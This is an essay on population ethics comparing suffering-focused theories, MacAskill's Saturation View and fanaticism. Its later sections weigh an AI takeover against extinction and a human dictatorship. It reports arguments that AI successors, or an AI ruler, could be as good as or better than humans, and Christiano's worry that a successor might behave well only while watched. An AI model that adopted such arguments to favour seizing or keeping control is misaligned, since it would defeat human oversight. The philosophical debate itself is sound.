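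Extinction caused by AI is different because the AI systems might remain and expand. They could create suffering minds as tools or in simulations, or threaten to create them in conflicts with one another. Making AI systems share human aims is therefore probably worthwhile under both downside-focused and upside-focused values. But a system that almost shares those aims might produce more suffering than one with unrelated goals, for instance by creating vast numbers of minds without ensuring that they are happy. Downside-focused values therefore support safety work to prevent the worst failures, for example by keeping systems open to correction and avoiding a race that leaves no time to notice mistakes. Upside-focused values support much of the same work, but also give great importance to survival itself.

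## Futures in which every added life is bad

Giving priority to suffering doesn't settle which suffering is worst. In Torment, 10⁹ new people each have a welfare of −100. In Bleak, 10¹³ new people each have a welfare of −1, a life only just bad enough to regret. If we sum welfare, Bleak is 100 times worse than Torment.

All five axiologies rank the two futures in this order, so anyone who thinks a billion lifetimes of torment are worse would need a different theory. With a critical level of 5, Bleak is more than 500 times worse, because each life counts for 5 units less.

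### Severe suffering against mild suffering

Counting suffering for more than happiness doesn't change the ranking, because the extra weight multiplies both totals by the same number. For Torment to be worse, badness would have to rise faster than welfare falls. Bleak has 10,000 times as many new people, so a life at −100 would have to be more than 10,000 times as bad as a life at −1. If the badness of a life were the square of its distance below 0, it would be exactly 10,000 times as bad, and the futures would tie. If badness rose more steeply than that, Torment would be worse, but a large enough population in Bleak would reverse the ranking. For example, if a life at −100 were a million times as bad as a life at −1, a version of Bleak with more than 10¹⁵ people would still be worse than Torment.

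Lexical views hold that enough severe suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering, so they need no ratio for weighing one against the other. Mogensen assumes this in arguing for the threshold view. Using the same pairs of higher and lower goods as before, Lexical Totalism gives Torment a total of (−10⁹, 0) and Bleak a total of (0, −10¹³), so Torment is worse however many people Bleak contains.

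The usual argument against such views goes from severe to mild suffering in small steps. It starts with the billion people in Torment. A hundred billion people at −99 would surely be worse, since each suffers almost as much and there are a hundred times as many of them. Ten trillion people at −98 would be worse still. After 99 steps there are 10²⁰⁷ people at −1, and if "worse than" is transitive, their world is worse than Torment. To avoid this conclusion, one has to reject one of the steps by holding, for instance, that some number of lives at −60 is worse than any number at −59.

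It is hard to believe that one unit of welfare could matter so much. A defender can reply that lives one unit apart on the whole-number scale may differ in kind, as the story of Haydn and the oyster suggests for good lives. Perhaps severe suffering includes something that mild suffering lacks, such as pain so intense that the person can think of nothing else. But pain seems to increase gradually from mild to severe, so a difference in kind may be less plausible here than for autonomy or friendship.

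Even if there is a gap, lexical views still face the problem of tiny risks. If severe suffering always comes first, lowering one person's risk of a terrible life by one part in 10¹⁰⁰ is better than preventing Bleak. This is an extreme case of fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormously good outcome to a certain, very good one, or accepting a certain, very bad outcome to avoid a tiny chance of an enormously worse one.

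### The average view when lives are already bad

The average view ranks Torment and Bleak sensibly only because the people in the Common past had good lives. Take instead a world of 10¹² lives at −50, and add 10¹² lives at −20. The average becomes

(10¹² × (−50) + 10¹² × (−20)) / (2 × 10¹²) = −35

The average view counts this as an improvement, although every new person has a life of suffering and nobody else benefits. Adding a trillion people at −50 instead would make no difference. Adding 10¹¹ excellent lives at 80 would raise the average only to about −38, so on this view it would be better to create the trillion people at −20.

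These cases would be more realistic if the average had to include animals. If most wild animals have bad lives, the average may already be below 0, and creating animals slightly less miserable than average would then count as an improvement.

### The Saturation View

The philosophers William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have developed a theory on which existing lives affect the value of new ones in a different way. MacAskill set it out in *The Saturation View*, a Forethought draft dated 24 April 2026. He calls the draft a first stab and plans to turn it into a paper with Tarsney, but no later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

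The theory starts from a comparison between two worlds with the same vast number of people. In the first, people have excellent lives that differ greatly from one another. In the second, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. MacAskill thinks the first world is better because of its variety, but standard theories favour the second because it has higher total and average wellbeing and no inequality.

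Two common principles lead to the same result. The first is that a change is an improvement if some people gain and nobody loses, so raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off person would make that world better. The second is that only welfare levels matter. The improved world has as many people as the world of copies, all at the same welfare level, so by this principle the two are equally good. Together, the principles imply that the world of copies is better than the original varied world. The issue could become practical if people learn to make digital minds, since anyone who wanted as much welfare as possible could find the most efficient mind and copy it indefinitely.

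On the Saturation View, an experience adds less value if many similar experiences exist. (The theory can use whole lives as its units, but MacAskill leans towards experiences.) Each experience has a type, which depends on qualities such as whether it is joyful or awe-inspiring, visual or tactile, simple or complex. Its welfare level is not part of its type. The types form a landscape in which similar ones lie close together, and a good experience adds intensity to its own place in the landscape and to places nearby. The positive intensity at a place s is

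I⁺(s) = sum of w × σ(t, s) over all good experiences

Here w is the welfare of an experience and t is its type. The weight σ(t, s) is 1 when s = t and falls to 0 beyond a limited distance from t, which may be greater for more intense experiences. Bad experiences contribute to a separate negative intensity, I⁻(s), in the same way.

A function f then turns intensity into value. It is concave, so each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and bounded, so it never exceeds 1. In the default version,

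Value = sum over all places s of C(s) × [f(I⁺(s)) − f(I⁻(s))]

where C(s) is the most that a place can contribute. With a continuous landscape, the sum becomes an integral. Because the C(s) add up to a finite amount, there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be.

MacAskill illustrates the theory with nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid and the function f(x) = x/(x + 1). The eight outer cells hold clearly good or clearly bad experiences, and the central cell holds those within 0.01 of neutral. An experience in an outer cell spreads its welfare evenly over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. An experience in the central cell affects only that cell.

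Suppose a world contains a single experience, with a welfare of 6, in the middle of the top row. It adds 1 unit of intensity to each of six cells, and f(1) = 0.5, so the value is 3. An exact copy would raise the intensity in those cells to 2 and the value to 4. If the second experience were in the middle of the bottom row instead, the two together would reach all nine cells, and the value would be 5. Copies of one experience can reach at most six cells, so their value stays below 6, but the value of a varied world can approach 9.

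### How the theory blocks the Repugnant Conclusion

In the nine-cell version, barely good experiences reach only the central cell, so their combined value stays below 1 however many there are. MacAskill uses this to block the Mere Addition Paradox. He starts with a population so large and varied that its value is almost 9. Making everyone better off and adding 10¹⁰⁰ barely good experiences improves the world slightly. The paradox's next step is an equal world of barely good experiences, but that would empty the outer cells and reduce the value to below 1. MacAskill accepts the principles behind the paradox only for changes that leave everyone's types unchanged.

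Whether Good is better than Crowded therefore depends on how varied their lives are, which the model futures leave out. In the full theory, each type reaches only a tiny part of the landscape, so a trillion copies of one excellent life could be worth less than Crowded if the lives in Crowded differed enough.

Blocking the conclusion also requires barely good experiences to cover only a small part of the landscape. MacAskill argues that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, have no barely good form, whereas a bicycle ride can be as close to neutral as one likes. He adds that the landscape need not describe anything independent of ethics, and that one may shape it to fit considered judgments, including that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant.

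In a comment on a forum summary of MacAskill's draft *The Saturation View* (2026), Paolo Lammens called this wishful thinking. It assumes something about what is possible to avoid an unwelcome conclusion about what is better, and barely good lives might be the more diverse ones. Shaping the landscape to fit the judgment certainly gives someone who doubts that judgment, as Huemer does, no reason to accept it.

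Lives that are barely good overall can also contain great joys and great miseries. A commenter on another copy of *The Saturation View* argued that such lives could vary endlessly, which would bring back even the Very Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill accepts that if experiences are the units, the theory implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with such lives. He doesn't find that version repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether others do.

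The theory violates one of Arrhenius's five conditions, General Non-Extreme Priority, the condition that a large enough gain to others outweighs a slight loss to one badly-off person, regardless of who else exists. Suppose the positive intensity in every cell is already 10⁵⁰. No amount of further happiness can then raise the total value by more than 9 × 10⁻⁵⁰. If the only suffering person is in a corner cell, that person's drop from −99 to −100 lowers the value by about 0.0015, and no gain to others can compensate for it. MacAskill keeps a weaker condition that applies only when the gains fall in a part of the landscape with enough room for value to increase.

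### Whether variety matters in itself

MacAskill compares variety across lives with variety within a life. Most people with an extremely long life ahead would probably decline to repeat their single best moment over and over, even if they were guaranteed not to get bored. Lammens doubts that anyone can imagine endless repetition without boredom. If Lammens is right, people count the harm of monotony twice, because the stated welfare levels already include it.

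Thornley objected that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replied in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (May 2026) that the judgment is about the pattern of value in the world, not what anyone gains. Anyone who gives art or nature a value of its own must say something similar. He also compared people to moments in a life. Someone who chooses varied experiences makes some moments less good than they could be, but this is no reason to think the life as a whole is worse.

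*The Reified Referent*, a later critique, develops Thornley's point with an example. Two people in sealed rooms never learn of each other. In one world, one has a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal, and in another, both have the meal. The experiences are equally good, so neither person would gain or lose by switching worlds, yet the Saturation View ranks the world with the massage higher. The author admits to being puzzled by the counterargument that nobody experiences a sum of welfare either, but answers that a sum at least contains only what people feel.

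The same essay raises the worry that valuing variety could encourage wider swings between joy and suffering. MacAskill's version reduces this danger because it does not count welfare level as part of an experience's type. He gave a similar answer to a reader who feared that the theory would favour giving extra resources to a few unusual people, saying that making someone richer or happier adds variety only if it also changes the nature of their experiences. An unequal world could still be better than an equal one if it were more varied.

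### Diverse Hell and Uniform Hell

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the theory comes from very bad worlds. In Diverse Hell, Satan creates an enormous number of people and gives each a distinctive form of torture. In Uniform Hell, the same number of people are all copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. Uniform Hell contains slightly more suffering, but in the nine-cell version it can rank as the better world, because its value stays above −6 while that of Diverse Hell can approach −9.

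MacAskill's intuition is that Diverse Hell is worse, though he is less sure of this than of his judgment about good lives. Traditional depictions of hell, such as Dante's, usually contain many different torments, but this is partly because each punishment has to fit its sin. In the story of Sisyphus, who must roll a boulder uphill for ever, the repetition is part of what makes the punishment terrifying.

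Several readers thought it implausible that varied tortures could be worse than the same amount of a single torture. MacAskill replied that his intuitions were mixed. He suggested that supporters of the view could treat all suffering as one type, which reaches the whole landscape equally. Variety would then make good worlds better without making bad worlds worse.

The draft also leaves open whether suffering should have a limit at all. It lists three possibilities, which have different consequences for Torment and Bleak.

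| How suffering counts | Lowest possible value | Worse future in the nine-cell version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds up without limit | none | Bleak, by a factor of 100 | Tiny chances of vast suffering can outweigh everything else |
| It saturates, with equal limits on good and bad | just above −9 | Torment | More suffering hardly matters where there is already a lot |
| It saturates, with a greater limit on bad than on good | below −9 | Torment | The same, and some suffering outweighs any possible happiness |

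When suffering saturates, Torment is worse because it affects more cells. If lives at −1 count as mild suffering, Bleak affects only the central cell and its value stays above −1. With equal limits, Torment comes close to −4 even if all its victims suffer in the same way in a corner cell, and close to −9 if their suffering is varied. This matches the judgment that severe suffering can be worse than any amount of mild suffering. The chain of small steps breaks where suffering becomes mild enough to affect only the central cell.

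But this ranking depends on details that the theory leaves open. If all suffering is one type with the same reach, as MacAskill suggested in May, both futures have values very close to −9, and Bleak is again worse, by less than a billionth of a unit. Lives at −1 might also contain agonies that joys almost offset. If experiences are the units, those agonies have the full reach of severe suffering, and Bleak could be as bad as Torment or worse.

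### Cheap suffering

In the nine-cell version, with suffering saturating in the same way as happiness, the nth unit of suffering in a cell lowers the value by

f(n) − f(n − 1) = 1 / (n × (n + 1))

The first unit reduces value by 0.5, the hundredth by about 0.0001 and the millionth by about 10⁻¹². MacAskill calls the result the "cheap suffering" problem. For any quantity of suffering, there are situations in which adding it along with one barely good life is better than doing nothing.

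Suppose every cell already contains a million units of suffering and there is no happiness anywhere. Any amount of further suffering would lower the value by less than 0.00001 in total. One mild pleasure at level 0.005 would raise the value by about 0.005, enough to outweigh all the further suffering. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave an extreme example. If enough people had already experienced certain kinds of bliss and torment, it could be good to move infinitely many people from that bliss to that torment so that one person could eat the world's first M&M.

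Tobias Häberli, another commenter on MacAskill's forum post, points out that from the victim's perspective, torture is no less bad because similar torture has happened before. A similar objection applies to the average view, under which suffering elsewhere also makes new suffering count for less. The Saturation View at least never treats new suffering as an improvement in itself. An addition that contains suffering can make a future better only if it also contains some happiness, however slight.

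Giving less weight to further suffering in the same cell would also affect which victims to help first. Suppose one cell contains 100 units of suffering and another contains a single unit, and that each unit affects only its own cell. Removing 99 of the 100 units improves the total by 0.49, but removing the single unit improves it by 0.5. Rare kinds of suffering would therefore often take priority over common ones. In a discussion of MacAskill's replies to critics of *The Saturation View*, one commenter inferred that suffering on factory farms would count for less than many people assume, because animals' experiences are less varied than those of humans.

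MacAskill's remedy is to make f almost a straight line until the amounts become very large. For example, f(x) = x / (1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10) stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line even halfway to its limit. Added suffering would then count for little only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies, where intuitions may be unreliable. Treating all suffering as one type would weaken this remedy, because every kind of suffering would then make added suffering of every other kind count for less.

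The remedy also makes the importance of suffering depend on facts that nobody can check, such as whether beings in distant galaxies have similar experiences. MacAskill answers that each experience covers so little of the landscape that aliens or ancient Egyptians would matter only if they were very similar to the people in question. Häberli replies that large enough numbers would still make a difference, and that the Repugnant Conclusion is also an objection about large numbers. If cases with large numbers count against the total view, they should count against its rival too.

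An infinite universe would make the problem worse. If infinitely many beings have had every type of experience, the landscape is full and nothing anyone does can change its value. MacAskill grants that we may live in such a universe. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, so that another good life still adds an infinitesimal amount. But any real difference, however improbable, outweighs an infinitesimal one. Choices would therefore depend almost entirely on what they would achieve if the landscape were not full.

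### Tiny chances of the worst outcomes

Letting suffering add up without limit would solve the problem of cheap suffering, but it leads to fanaticism. Compare Torment for certain with a gamble that almost always gives Good but has one chance in 10²⁰ of producing 10³² lives at −100. On the total view, the value of the gamble is about

8 × 10¹³ − 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁴ = −2 × 10¹³

which is lower than Torment's −10¹¹. The total view therefore ranks certain Torment above a gamble that is almost sure to give Good.

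A theory that limits how much value happiness can add, but not how much suffering can subtract, has even stranger results, because happiness can offset only a limited amount of suffering. In MacAskill's example, such a theory implies that the certainty of a billion galaxies of suffering is better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a minuscule chance of adding enough barely bad lives. Because those lives are almost worth living, the example combines fanaticism with a negative counterpart of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

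Fanaticism is hard to dismiss because it, too, follows from a series of plausible steps. A 99.9% chance of ten times as much suffering as in Torment seems worse than Torment for certain. If we reduce the probability by the same proportion and multiply the suffering by ten again, the prospect seems worse still. After 50,000 steps, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻²², but the suffering is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as great. If each step makes the prospect worse, this final one is worse than certain Torment.

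MacAskill uses an argument of this form about good outcomes, and replies that the steps should stop once extra happiness would only repeat what already exists in abundance. In general, if no future can be better than V_max or worse than V_min, an event with probability p can change expected value by at most

p × (V_max − V_min)

In the nine-cell version, a one in 10²⁰ chance can therefore make a difference of at most 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. This limit seems natural for happiness but is much harder to accept for suffering, because additional victims hardly count near it.

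MacAskill argues that any theory with a lower limit will have similar trouble if people also maximise expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering, and someone can either act or do nothing. Acting adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If the existing suffering is great enough, a theory with a lower limit favours acting. One must therefore accept fanaticism, accept choices like this one, or give up maximising expected value.

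A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why MacAskill had not used a logarithm, which rises ever more slowly without reaching a limit. The reader noted that the Repugnant Conclusion would return, although it would take far more people. Applied to suffering, such a function would have both problems. A trillion more victims would hardly matter if there were already enough, and a sufficiently enormous outcome could still dominate however small its probability.

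Moving the lower limit only exchanges one problem for the other. If suffering adds up almost linearly until it reaches the equivalent of 10³² terrible lives, further suffering would matter little only in worlds far worse than any of the model futures. But one chance in 10²⁰ of reaching that point would count about as much as 10¹² terrible lives for certain, a thousand times as many as in Torment. Someone who finds this fanatical can choose a limit closer to zero, but further suffering will then matter little even in worlds that are less bad.

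## An AI takeover compared with an empty world and with a human dictatorship

The futures compared so far differ only in the lives that come after the present generation. A hostile AI might also kill everyone alive now, while a dictator who used AI to seize power would probably leave most people alive.

Three outcomes need separate treatment. In the first, AI kills everyone and leaves no conscious minds, perhaps because the remaining machines feel nothing. In the second, AI kills everyone but builds a civilisation of conscious minds. In the third, one person uses AI to rule the world permanently.

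### Counting the people alive now

Suppose eight billion people are alive and each has an 80-year life worth 10 units, so each year is worth an eighth of a unit. On average they have 40 years left, worth 5 units. Killing them all painlessly removes 8 × 10⁹ × 5 = 4 × 10¹⁰ units. Suppose the dictatorship instead takes one unit from each of their lives and has 10¹² later subjects, whose lives are worth 2 units each. The AI civilisation also has 10¹² minds, which flourish in one version and have slightly bad lives in the other.

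| Outcome | Total view | Critical level 5 | Average view | Negative utilitarianism | Asymmetric person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, no minds follow | −4 × 10¹⁰ | −4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.6 | 0 | −4 × 10¹⁰ |
| AI kills everyone, 10¹² AI minds at 80 | 8 × 10¹³ | 7.5 × 10¹³ | 73.6 | 0 | −4 × 10¹⁰ |
| AI kills everyone, 10¹² AI minds at −1 | −1.04 × 10¹² | −6.04 × 10¹² | −0.04 | −10¹² | −1.04 × 10¹² |
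| Dictatorship, 10¹² subjects at 2 | 1.99 × 10¹² | −3.01 × 10¹² | 2.7 | 0 | −8 × 10⁹ |

Only negative utilitarianism gives no weight to the killing, because in this model nobody's life as a whole falls below 0. On the total view the deaths count, but the later population soon outweighs them. The AI civilisation is better than the dictatorship if its minds live better than the dictator's subjects by more than 0.032 units each, which is about three months of an ordinary life today. The margin is the same on the critical-level and average views, because the two populations are equally large. On the asymmetric view, the dictatorship is better because no amount of flourishing among the AI minds makes up for the killing.

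The critical-level and average views give a more disturbing result when everyone is murdered and no minds follow. Both rank this outcome above the dictatorship, even though all the dictator's subjects have lives worth living. For the dictatorship to rank higher, its subjects would need a welfare level of almost 5 on the critical-level view and about 9.6 on the average view. On the total view, any level above a point just below 0 is enough.

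A real dictatorship would also have victims. If one subject in a thousand lived at −100, the regime would contain a billion terrible lives, as many as in Torment. On the asymmetric view, its value would then be about −1.08 × 10¹¹, which is worse than the killing of everyone. About one such victim per 3,000 subjects is enough to reverse the ranking.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres sorts views about human extinction by what makes it bad on each view, and distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad at least insofar as it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, but people disagree about whether anything else about it matters.

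On equivalence views, human extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. If an AI persuaded everyone, by good arguments and without coercion, to stop having children, and humanity faded away over 120 years, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in that. If the AI killed everyone instead, the same theorist would regard it as the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have so many victims. Torres, who holds a qualified version of this view, adds that the last people might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because they could not be comforted by the thought that life would go on. Equivalence theorists disagree about a sudden and painless killing. Those who agree with Epicurus that death cannot harm the person who dies have little to object to, while the rest still think it terrible.

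If an AI takeover and an empty world involve the same deaths, equivalence views treat them as equally bad cases of human extinction. Someone who holds such a view can still care whether the AI minds suffer, but this is an ordinary concern about suffering, separate from the end of humanity.

Further-loss views also count what the world lacks once people have gone. In the best-known example, Parfit thought that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people was much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because only the last prevents all future generations from existing. The loss might consist of future happiness, unfinished projects such as completing science, art that nobody is left to look after, or the only beings in the universe able to act for moral reasons.

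An AI civilisation could make up for some of these losses but not others. Happy AI minds could replace the lost happiness and complete the science, and they might also be moral agents. But the first two outcomes would both end human friendships, songs and jokes, which some people want to continue. The second may not even count as human extinction, since Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if they have at least comparable moral status. Two people who agree that humanity must survive may therefore disagree about whether it would have survived if only its AI descendants remained.

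Pro-extinctionist views hold that human extinction would be better than humanity's continued existence. Most of their supporters still condemn killing. Benatar, for example, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and accepts only the second. How these views rank the AI outcomes depends on why their supporters object to human existence. The nineteenth-century pessimist Eduard von Hartmann hoped that science would one day end all life in the universe, because he thought existence was full of suffering. By that reasoning, a civilisation of conscious machines is worse than a world with no minds, because the suffering continues. Someone who wants humans gone for the sake of forests and animals would judge an AI takeover by what the machines did to the Earth.

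Which of Torres's groups someone belongs to depends on both their axiology and what the future would otherwise be like. For example, the average view counts being extinct as a huge further loss if the future would otherwise be Good, but as an improvement if it would otherwise be Crowded.

### Superintelligence for the sake of existing people

A theory that counts only existing people can favour taking enormous risks with AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than themselves if only the interests of people already alive count, and not those of future generations or AI minds with moral status. He compares developing such an AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because 170,000 people already die every day.

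The simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, better medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on how much the promised medicine would lengthen and improve life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also doubled the quality of life, the limit would be 67%.

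Waiting may make the launch safer, so Bostrom also works out the best delay. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives people the most years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, suppose that research cuts the risk by a fifth each year. If the risk starts at 5%, the model recommends launching at once. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about three years, and if it starts at 80%, about nine. In both of the cases that call for waiting, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to just under 10%. After that, another year of research would save less life than ordinary deaths would take. Very fast progress shortens the delay because the work is soon done, and very slow progress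 shortens it because waiting achieves so little.

Other versions of the model change the length of the delay but not the overall pattern. A longer wait is better for people who are reluctant to gamble with the years they already expect to live. Giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time to wait. A pause is most useful once a system is ready, when researchers can test the system itself, and Bostrom sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The paper doesn't recommend any policy, partly because real attempts at a pause could go wrong. Governments might move the work into secret military projects, or enforce the pause with a control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. In that case, a measure meant to prevent an AI takeover or an empty world would make a human dictatorship more likely.

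The main objection to a calculation like this is that it leaves out nearly everyone the decision could affect. Suppose that Good would follow with or without superintelligence, unless an AI killed everyone and left no minds. At an eighth of a unit a year, 1,360 extra years are worth 170 units to each person, or 1.36 × 10¹² units to eight billion people. On the total view, that is less than 2% of the value of Good, so an immediate launch would be unjustified if the risk of an AI killing everyone were above about 1.7%.

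If the AI would instead replace humanity with 10¹² minds at level 80, the limit under the total view returns to 97%. The later population is then equally valuable whether or not the AI kills everyone, so only the interests of existing people make a difference.

Bostrom has described the stance as one possible part of a more complex view. In a note introducing an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned a second analysis from an impersonal point of view but set it aside because of length.

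One critic replied that it doesn't capture what existing people want, because they care about the future of humanity. Almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Governments also plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone alive. Bostrom answered that they spend far more on the living and often leave debts to their successors. Both observations can be true, because people can give future generations some weight but not much. In the example above, even a weight of one hundredth would lower the acceptable risk from 97% to about 62%.

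The researcher Matthew Barnett makes a similar case against delay with simpler arithmetic. Suppose that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction. If 68 million people a year die of causes that advanced AI could have prevented, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population, and remove a 1% chance that everyone dies. A critic accepted that, if future lives count for nothing, a pause has to lower the risk by roughly one percentage point a year to be worthwhile, but he expected it to do better than that. On this point they disagreed about how much a pause would reduce the risk, which moral theory couldn't settle.

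### Which AI systems would make good successors

If the second outcome could be nearly as good as Good, what the AI minds would be like matters a great deal. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which AI systems would be good successors even if they were unaligned, meaning not trying to do what people wanted. He thought this might be the most important question in moral philosophy at the time, because hardly anyone had worked on it and it needed an answer before people built such systems.

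Some people feel we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AI to children. He thinks comparing AI to companies would be just as accurate, and an automated corporation might spread through the universe maximising its profit for ever.

Christiano's example of a possible good successor is deliberately far-fetched. People simulate the Earth, rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand over control. The new civilisation would run on computers, so its members could think much faster than we do and would have little to fear from ecological disaster. Christiano would hand over control only to a civilisation that would do the same for others if it were in our position. This is a version of the golden rule, since people facing extinction might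 hope that someone more powerful would do this for them.

The test would be hard to carry out. Its designers would need to know how the simulated people would behave when choosing a successor of their own, and that choice might involve simulations too large to run inside the first one. The simulated people might also work out that they were being watched and behave well for that reason. Even if the successor were probably good, Christiano would prefer aligned AI, because people can still hand over control later but probably cannot get it back once they have given it up.

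Christiano also thinks that what an AI wants matters much more than what it feels. A contented AI could fill the universe with things that feel nothing, and its own contentment would be tiny compared with what might have existed. An AI indifferent to suffering could do worse than waste the universe, by building vast numbers of workers that feel pain. One participant in the discussion pointed out that pain seems to have evolved as an efficient way of steering animals. An AI might make its workers feel pain for the same reason.

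### Whether an impartial utilitarian should prefer human successors

Barnett argues that an impartial utilitarian has no built-in reason to prefer human successors. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would eliminate all the future's value. An AI that killed humanity might leave a thriving civilisation, so the usual argument for making the prevention of extinction the top priority doesn't apply automatically. Barnett compares replacement by AI to the replacement of one human generation by the next, since in each case everyone now alive dies and different minds inherit the world. He still thinks the killing would be terrible for its victims, but he rejects the further idea that the survival of the species matters more than any of its members, which he regards as partiality towards a biological category.

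The argument depends on AIs having lives that matter, and Barnett gives several reasons to expect that they will. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness may arise fairly easily. Many theories explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that machines could also do. A person who longs for an expensive watch is happy to get it, even if the desire looks arbitrary, and the same could be true of an AI with arbitrary-looking goals. AI systems also learn from human writing, so they probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable.

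People don't reliably promote total welfare either. Most would rather protect wild habitats than change them to relieve wild animals' suffering, and a rich human society might choose to stay small. Barnett concludes that, on the total view, aligning AI with human wishes could be good, bad or roughly neutral. He thinks alignment is clearly valuable if existing people are what matters.

A critic doubted that an argument about pleasure and pain in animals carries over to machines. An animal has to learn with the same brain that it acts with, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to make that possible. Developers usually train an AI by adjusting its network from outside, and the network never receives the reward as something it could feel. This is a reason to doubt that an AI would feel pleasure and pain specifically, though they could still arise in some other way.

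Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thinks Barnett is wrong about where most of the value would come from. Greenblatt expects almost all of it to come from deliberate attempts to create good lives, because minds designed to flourish could be far more numerous and better off than minds that exist to do a job or that buy things for themselves. The important question is then whether humans or AI systems are more likely to make such attempts.

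Greenblatt gives some reasons to favour humans. People with very long lives and excellent advice would have time to reconsider their values, and some of the richest people already say they devote large fractions of their wealth to helping others. Even if people who wanted to create as much good as possible owned only a tenth of resources, they might be able to buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply, because the rest might prefer to compete for status symbols such as land on Earth. Greenblatt also expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own considered views than AI systems would, since training may leave AI systems with messy and peculiar goals. Even two successors might both want to create good experiences but disagree so much about which ones are good that each would achieve only a hundredth of what was possible by the other's standards.

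Barnett replied that happiness an AI seeks for itself counts for as much as happiness that someone creates out of kindness. That is correct on the total view, but it does not answer the point about numbers, because if ten billion people spend everything on themselves, there are still only ten billion people. Barnett's better reply is to ask why humans should be more likely than AI systems to create happy minds on a vast scale. Greenblatt's comments only partly answer this, and he made clear that he was explaining what Barnett had overlooked, not making the full case for human control.

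Another critic offered a simple model with a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts. In the model, humanity holds a thousand of these sets in equal shares, including yours. If people stay in control, your values get a thousandth of the influence. If an AI instead acquires some of the million sets at random, your values get an expected share of only a millionth. The number of sets the AI acquires doesn't change this, because acquiring more makes yours more likely to be included but proportionally reduces its share if it is.

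The thousandfold gap comes entirely from the assumption that the AI picks its values at random. If it learned them from people and drew them from humanity's thousand sets, the expected share would be the same as under human control. Barnett also asked why the argument didn't apply to future humans, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. The critic answered that he shares much more background with future people than with AI systems. That is plausible, but the size of the gap then depends on how training shapes AI values, and neither of them had good evidence about that.

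### Facts and values in this dispute

On the total view, the expected value of an AI civilisation, leaving aside the killing that preceded it, is

p × N × w

where p is the probability that its members are conscious, N is their number and w is their average welfare if they are. If p is one half, AI minds at level 80 would have to be twice as numerous as the people in Good to have the same expected value. Most of the disagreement between Barnett and Greenblatt is about these three quantities. They could accept the same axiology and still disagree about whether AI successors would be worse than human ones.

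Some of Barnett's other critics disagree with him about what is valuable. One simply values the continuation of human civilisation. Another argued that an AI will not share human values, so a universe under its control would be worse by human standards. Barnett replied that "human values" might mean those of one person, of everyone now alive or of the whole species over time, and that these often conflict. His reply shows that the phrase is unclear, but someone can still care about human civilisation for its own sake, just as someone can care only about sentience. Two people with these views could still disagree about an AI takeover after learning that the machines were conscious and happy.

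The choice of axiology also affects which facts are worth finding out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 10¹² conscious AI minds would live at level 80 and a 10% chance that they would live at −100. On the total view, the expected value is 6.2 × 10¹³, about three quarters of the value of Good. On the asymmetric view, it is −10¹³, which is 250 times as bad as killing everyone alive today. We would therefore mainly need to know how the minds would fare on average if we held the total view, and how likely they are to suffer if we held the asymmetric view. The number of minds would matter little on the average view, since ten times as many at level 80 would raise the average only from 73.6 to 79.3. If variety among minds also had value, we would need to know how much they differed from one another.

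### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

The researcher Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a takeover by a human might be worse than a takeover by AI. People fall well short of their own moral standards, and evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. Developers can choose what behaviour to reward in an AI and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Current AI systems are also usually more patient and honest than most people. A randomly chosen AI might therefore be a better ruler than a randomly chosen human.

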